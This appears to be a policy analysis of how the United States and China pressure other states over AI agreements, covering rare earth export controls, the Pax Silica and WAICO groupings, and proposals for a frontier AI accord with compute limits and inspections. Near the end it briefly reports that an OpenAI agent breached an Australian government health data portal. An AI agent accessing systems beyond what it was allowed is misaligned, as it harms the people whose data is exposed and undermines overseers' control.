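China's strongest means of pressure is its control of minerals. It refined 91 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). These metals go into motors, weapons and electronics. China has imposed three main sets of controls since late 2024, though it had suspended two of them by late 2026.

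| Controls | Whom they cover | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, December 2024 | Buyers in the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths, April 2025 | Buyers in all countries | In force |
| Wider controls, October 2025 | Buyers in all countries, including for some goods made outside China | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

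The October 2025 controls resemble the American rule on foreign products. A company outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to export goods if Chinese rare earth materials made up more than 0.1 per cent of their value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). President Trump threatened 100 per cent tariffs in response. China suspended the controls after he and President Xi agreed on a trade truce, so the controls helped China bargain with the United States. The United States had no comparable weakness when it pressed its allies during the Cold War.

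China can also aim supply restrictions at a single American ally. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which supplied chips that European carmakers needed. The Netherlands suspended its order in November, after China had begun allowing shipments again. The Dutch government called this a gesture of goodwill, but it had good reason to want the shortage to end.

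Export restrictions encourage buyers to find other sources. Chinese rare earth shipments to Japan reportedly stopped for about two months during a dispute in 2010. Japan then invested in an Australian producer and reduced its dependence on China from around 90 per cent to around 60 per cent over the following decade. That is too slow to help a government that has to decide on a treaty within a year. China also loses sales and damages its reputation as a reliable supplier each time it cuts off a buyer.

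Infrastructure finance is easier to direct at one government, since China negotiates each project separately. China has given grants or loans for AI-related projects in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to the research group AidData, as cited in The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026). China could use this finance to influence those governments, but the figure is not evidence that it has asked any of them to sign an AI agreement. Loans give China the most leverage before it pays them out, because afterwards the borrower has the power station or data centre and China needs the borrower to repay.

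Anyone who has downloaded one of China's openly released models can keep running it, so China cannot take it away from a government that rejects its proposals. Open models therefore give China little to threaten with, but they also weaken American threats. A country that can switch to a good Chinese model loses less (a smaller L in the decision rule) if the United States cuts off its access, though it would still need chips to run the model. China could become more selective, since it is considering limits on overseas access to some of its leading models, according to NDTV's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Competition With China*, a Reuters report.

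### Pax Silica and the demand to choose

The clearest apparent case of pressure over an AI agreement involves Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its non-binding declaration with the United States in December 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore joins US-led multilateral 'Pax Silica' partnership on artificial intelligence*. India was not on the initial list, which raised concern there that a trade dispute was damaging relations with the United States. It joined in February 2026, after the two governments agreed on the outline of a trade deal, as Financial Express' *India-US sign Pax Silica declaration* reports. The United States may have withheld membership as a bargaining tool, but the order of events alone does not establish this.

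Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and WAICO three weeks later. The draft American letter of August responded to this kind of double membership. It was addressed to signatories of a separate American statement on AI opportunity and warned them that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". Most Pax Silica members stayed out of WAICO in July, before the draft appeared, so it cannot explain their decision. Japan and Australia would probably have stayed out anyway.

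By October the United States had publicly taken much the same position. The State Department said that countries could not be trusted partners in Pax Silica "while substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision, according to Daily Excelsior's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. Because the restriction covered only "substantively engaging", a government could remain a member of WAICO and claim that it did little there.

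Kazakhstan showed no sign of giving in. Four days after the draft became public, its academy of sciences agreed to build an AI research platform with its Chinese counterpart, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). A presidential aide in neighbouring Uzbekistan, which belongs to WAICO but not to Pax Silica, said the country wanted both American chips and cheaper Chinese models. In October, RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* still counted Kazakhstan as a member of both groups, and as the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories that had also joined WAICO.

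The decision rule suggests why. The draft threatened exclusion from Pax Silica, which offers members shared investment opportunities, but it apparently did not threaten to block chips. Kazakhstan has an investment deal worth up to 10 billion dollars that involves the American chip company Nvidia, and losing that deal would hurt it far more than exclusion would. Expelling Kazakhstan would also cost the United States a partner whose minerals were a main reason for admitting it. Kazakh officials could therefore doubt that the United States would act, and expect the loss to be bearable if it did.

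Membership in Pax Silica may become more valuable. On 15 November, ten participants signed a declaration in San Francisco that proposed working groups on supply chains, security and the use of AI, according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). Kazakhstan did not sign, but neither did Germany, the Netherlands or the EU, so Kazakhstan's absence does not show that the United States was punishing it.

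Singapore could be a better test than Kazakhstan. It was an original signatory of Pax Silica, and The Korea Times reports that it is considering whether to join WAICO. It also depends heavily on trade in advanced technology, so the United States could threaten it with a larger loss. If Singapore stays out, that alone won't show that US pressure worked, because it may decide that WAICO offers it too little.

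## Would pressure decide who joins a frontier AI accord?

A frontier AI accord would be an agreement between states to limit, verify or coordinate the development of the most capable AI systems. No such accord exists, and the closest thing is a dialogue between the United States and China, whose companies build most of these systems.

### What the United States and China have agreed

After President Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence".

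Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The channel was still not working in mid-November, and senior officials were contacting each other directly, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

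Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

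Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but did not give their content or a date, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The day before, he had told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA's analysis *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. He seems more willing to bargain with China alone than to join a wider agreement. He and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

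None of this gives other states anything to join. But in September, 20 countries and the EU called for measures to control frontier models. Norway and Finland led the group, which included Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). The Netherlands also signed, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026). Britain did not sign. At a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to start discussing a common framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

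### How the proposals would bring states in

One detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people until it can be done safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, and would have to approve and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. This would demand a lot of the two leaders, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used about four times the 10<sup>24</sup> limit by early 2025.

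Scher and colleagues want every country covered because a pause by only a few would soon lose its effect. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause, and that if only the United States and China paused, a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They expect most governments to join once they understand the risks. Others could receive "benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use", and would face economic sanctions if these were not enough. In the decision rule, the benefits raise G and the sanctions add an expected loss for staying out.

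*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is stricter with outsiders. Only members could own or operate AI chips and chip factories that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised ("Non-Parties are denied such access"). Members would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, at declared sites open to inspection.

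Sixteen H100s running at full theoretical speed would take about two years to reach the training limit. A data centre with 100,000 of them would take less than three hours. The rules would therefore place almost no burden on a state with few chips, while a state with large data centres would have to accept constant monitoring.

The two texts also give smaller states different amounts of control. Scher and colleagues propose starting with an executive council of only the United States and China. The draft treaty's council would have 15 seats, ten of them elected, so a smaller state would have some chance of voting on the limits it had to obey.

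Under another proposal, an agreement would start without either great power. Middle powers, which have diplomatic or industrial weight but cannot set terms for the great powers, would agree to restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. If a non-member continued dangerous research, the members would together impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, then complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence. It is hard to believe they would take that last step against two nuclear-armed states, and the UN Charter recognises self-defence against an armed attack, not research.

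The middle-power treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. By rough current figures, the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia have about 30 per cent of output but only 9 per cent of population. The EU and India together would narrowly meet both thresholds. Without India or China, the coalition would need several countries as populous as Indonesia, Nigeria or Brazil. The treaty could not take effect with only American allies as members, and a great power that wanted to stop it could concentrate its pressure on India.

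### What five states have at stake

A state's decision would depend on what it could withhold from the great powers and what they could withhold from it.

| | What the great powers want from it | What it wants from them |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines | American protection and machine parts, sales to China |
| Japan | Chip-making equipment and materials | American protection, Chinese rare earths |
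| South Korea | Memory for AI chips | American protection, access to its factories and customers in China |
| UAE | Sites, electricity and money for data centres | Licences for American chips |
| Laos, as a state with little computing power | A promise not to host banned work | Finance and access to AI models |

### If both powers sponsor the accord

A reluctant state could not play one sponsor off against the other, as West Germany found in 1968 when both superpowers wanted it in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Pressure would be strongest in this case, but many states would need little of it because joining would please both their protector and their largest trading partners.

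The Netherlands would gain a common rule to replace the present dispute over its restricting ASML while American companies still sell some AI chips to China. The main risk is that limits on training would reduce demand for ASML's machines. If the Netherlands stayed out, ASML could lose both American parts and Chinese customers. But the sponsors could not easily replace ASML, so the Dutch government could ask for something in return. Scher and colleagues suggest that states with "specific leverage over AI development" might join the executive council.

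Japan and South Korea would gain relief from an AI race between the United States, their protector, and China, their most powerful neighbour. Both would want to be sure that the accord covered North Korea. They would also give up the chance to match the best American and Chinese models, because the plan limits new training but allows the use of existing systems. The NPT created a similar inequality, and Japan might ask for a time limit on the accord, as West Germany did with the NPT. South Korea would probably also sell fewer memory chips.

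The UAE would have the most to lose by refusing to join. It is planning a five-gigawatt AI campus with American partners, costing more than $30 billion, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026). The campus would be little use without new chips. As a member, the UAE would have to admit inspectors and turn away customers who wanted to train large models. But it might still benefit. Chiara Spina of the business school Insead told The National that the country could compete by offering data centres that "proved to be extremely safe".

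Laos would accept limits on work it cannot afford anyway, in return for access to AI services. The sponsors would not need to threaten it, but they might have to pay for its inspectors and officials. Otherwise, a company trying to escape the rules could offer to build a data centre there.

### If one power sponsors it and the other opposes it

If the United States sponsored an accord and China refused to join, the American government would be unlikely to halt training at its own companies while Chinese companies continued. The accord would more likely restrict China's access to chips than stop training among its members. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would then mostly be formalising controls they already have, so moderate pressure might be enough to get them to join.

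They would risk Chinese retaliation. China could withhold rare earths from all three, and South Korean companies also have memory factories in China. The UAE would probably accept this risk because it needs American chips. It has already signed the San Francisco declaration on AI supply chains, along with Japan and South Korea. An American official expected the Netherlands to sign a week after them, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Laos could stay out more easily. It borrows heavily from China, has few chips to lose and could keep using Chinese models it had already downloaded.

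If China sponsored the accord and the United States opposed it, the three allies would be reluctant to join even without an American threat, because they would have to let an agency in which China had a leading role inspect their data centres and chip factories. All three have differed from the United States on UN resolutions about military AI, but those resolutions committed them to little. The mine and nuclear bans suggest that the allies' decision would depend on whether the United States could still defend them if they joined. If American forces came to rely on frontier AI, the allies would see an accord limiting it as more like the nuclear ban.

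The United States could also put direct pressure on the UAE. In November 2026 it began requiring an American licence for data centres worldwide that sell large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies, according to Gulf News' *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on US companies building data centres overseas*. It could use similar licence rules against members of an accord it disliked. Laos would have less to fear and could expect some Chinese finance for joining.

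A threat influences a decision only if the target can avoid the punishment by complying. On 20 November Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres abroad, adding to the risks for Gulf projects worth $153 billion, according to MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026) notes that he had not discussed the idea with his cabinet and that only Congress can impose taxes. If the UAE expected to lose its American investors whatever it did, the threat would give it no reason to follow American wishes on an accord.

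### If both oppose it

The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could slow AI development in both the United States and China by jointly withholding chipmaking machines, materials and memory chips, but they would risk retaliation from both. Japan and South Korea, which have nuclear-armed neighbours, would also fear losing American protection. Every member of the accord would also have to restrict its use of American and Chinese AI services, which include most of the best ones.

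Under the middle-power proposal, members would act in unison to spread retaliation among them, but the great powers could punish only one. Suppose ten members each gain 10 from the treaty, and the United States responds by imposing a loss of 60 on the Netherlands alone. The Netherlands is then 50 worse off than if it had stayed out. The other nine could keep it in the treaty by paying it a little over 50 in total, or about 6 each, leaving each with a gain of about 4. Without such a fund, the most important supplier would take the largest risk.

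The delay before the treaty took effect would not protect the first signatory either. The suppliers would do better to sign together, as in the earlier example of five states that wait for one another.

The UAE signed the call for controls in September, but it would be unlikely to join a coalition that both powers opposed. It needs a continuing supply of chips, and no member could replace Nvidia as its supplier. Laos would add little to the coalition's economic weight, and joining would put its access to Chinese finance and AI services at risk.

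A milder version would make access to members' markets depend on safety rules. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members require independent audits and pre-release testing, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). President Macron of France made a similar suggestion to the Barbados summit. AI companies could meet these conditions without their governments joining any accord. But companies can also keep a model out of a market, as some have done in Europe, and the United States has threatened tariffs over foreign digital rules.

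Commentators disagree about how much choice middle powers have. Gideon Rachman, in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), argues that American and Chinese dominance of AI will worsen their already dangerous dependence. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can preserve meaningful choice by working together, although none can match either great power on its own. A choice of suppliers would help them resist pressure, but it would not let them force the great powers to stop.

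### Where the nuclear comparison holds

AI chips resemble the material for nuclear weapons because developers need large quantities and few suppliers can provide them. An accord's sponsors could supply chips to members, inspect those members and refuse to supply outsiders, much as the NPT offers help with nuclear energy in return for inspections. Pressure might work better than it did over nuclear weapons, because an ally would find it very hard to replace both ASML and Nvidia, and the United States could threaten to withdraw chips and protection together.

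The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let its main sponsors keep their nuclear weapons, but a frontier AI accord would have to limit the sponsors' own companies. The United States and China could press the Netherlands to join, but neither could easily press the other. Whether they accepted limits themselves would matter more than how many allies they brought in.

An AI accord could also tolerate fewer holdouts than the NPT, which has survived the refusal of India, Pakistan and Israel to join and the departure of North Korea. The notes to the draft AI treaty compare the danger of a single superintelligence built by a non-member to a mass nuclear exchange. If that is right, 190 willing members would not make up for one capable state outside. But a state with few chips could stay out for a while without much danger, so the sponsors could concentrate their pressure on the few capable states.

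Fear of AI could make pressure less important. Australia was among the countries calling for controls in September, and it has reported that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. A government that expects worse incidents may join an accord without being pushed, or accept an American rebuke for supporting one. Governments that have seen no such harm may care more about American disapproval.

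MIRI prefers to compare the plan in *The Coalition* (2025) to wartime coalitions. The United States and the Soviet Union fought Germany together despite their rivalry, and Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. MIRI argues that governments would cooperate similarly if they considered superintelligence as serious a threat. It also argues that they would have to stop everyone from building it, not just keep it from spreading.

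This comparison helps explain why rivals might start an accord, but it gives less reason to expect them to keep it for long. The Chinese parties resumed their civil war soon after Japan's defeat, whereas MIRI's halt could last for decades. The wartime allies also had a common enemy clearly separate from them, but a member of an AI accord could be tempted to build the forbidden system itself if it thought it could control the result.

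### Would an accord sacrifice American leadership?

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that binding limits would let other countries catch up with or overtake the United States. They expect states to cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake, and they doubt that AI agreements would ever bind authoritarian governments. They also think inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code, which companies and governments would refuse to give.

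Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up the American lead, but argue that racing is more dangerous because nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system. Their agreement would restrict China at the same time, and would check compliance largely by locating chips and monitoring their use. If the checks work, this answers the objection that only the United States would stop.

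The US lead may also be smaller than the objection implies. If a Chinese company could catch up within about six months, the United States would give up little time. But six months could matter a great deal if AI systems had begun to speed up their own development.

China might object to an accord for the opposite reason. A limit on new training would leave the United States with the better existing models and China with less chance to overtake it. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

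The disagreement depends mainly on how likely disaster is and how well inspectors could detect cheating. Someone who thinks disaster is very unlikely has little reason to accept even a perfectly enforced limit. People who think it is likely might accept losing the American lead but still reject a treaty that China could secretly break. Pressuring allies would not resolve either question, and the US Senate would still have to approve a treaty.

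### Could allies move a reluctant great power?

Allies have sometimes made the United States give up a policy that depended on them. It lifted its pipeline sanctions in 1982 and later dropped its aid penalties over the International Criminal Court. In both cases the allies ended American pressure but did not bring the United States into an agreement. The United States also stayed out of the mine ban even though nearly all of its NATO allies joined.

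An ally may have more success persuading a great power whose leader already half agrees. In the spring of 1963 Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, urged President Kennedy to try again for a ban on nuclear tests, and the two sent a joint proposal to Moscow. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban that August. Kennedy had already wanted a ban, so Macmillan probably strengthened his resolve more than he changed his mind. The Cuban missile crisis the previous autumn had also made both superpowers more willing to agree.

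Trump's position leaves a similar opening. He rejects global regulation, but CNA reports that he told Fox News he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together. Allies could offer to help with shared tests or a common definition of a serious incident, which the two governments would need anyway. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to lead work on a global agreement. Geneva will host the next AI summit in June 2027.

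American politics may also help America's allies. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and The National expects lawmakers to push for tighter AI regulation. Congress cannot make a president negotiate a treaty, but it could pass testing rules that allies could then copy. Allies have fewer ways to influence China, whose only treaty ally is North Korea. China's trading partners might have more success, especially those it wants to join its own AI organisation.

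### Signing without complying

Pressure can lead a government to sign an accord that it does not want to comply with. Suppose a state would lose 12 units by complying but would face an expected penalty of 15 for staying out, so it signs. It could then avoid the loss by cheating, but would face a penalty of 30 if inspectors caught it. It would comply only if it thought the chance of being caught was above 40 per cent. For a willing member that would lose only 3 by complying, a chance above 10 per cent would be enough. States that joined under pressure would therefore need closer inspection than the rest.

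Earlier treaties give reason for caution, because some states joined them and then broke them. The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and then ran a large secret weapons programme. Taiwan continued its nuclear weapons work after ratifying the NPT. Kelley's study of the International Criminal Court is more encouraging, because it found that some members kept their commitment even though doing so hurt their interests. But those members had chosen to join the court, so her findings may not apply to states that signed an AI accord to escape a penalty.

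Compliance would be easier to check in some countries than in others. A large data centre uses so much electricity and so many specialised chips that inspectors would have a good chance of finding it. They would find it much harder to detect a small team working on better training methods, which could make a permitted amount of computing more dangerous. Scher and colleagues propose relying partly on interviews and whistleblowers to uncover such research. This works best where scientists can safely report their own government, which is more likely in the Netherlands than in China or the UAE.
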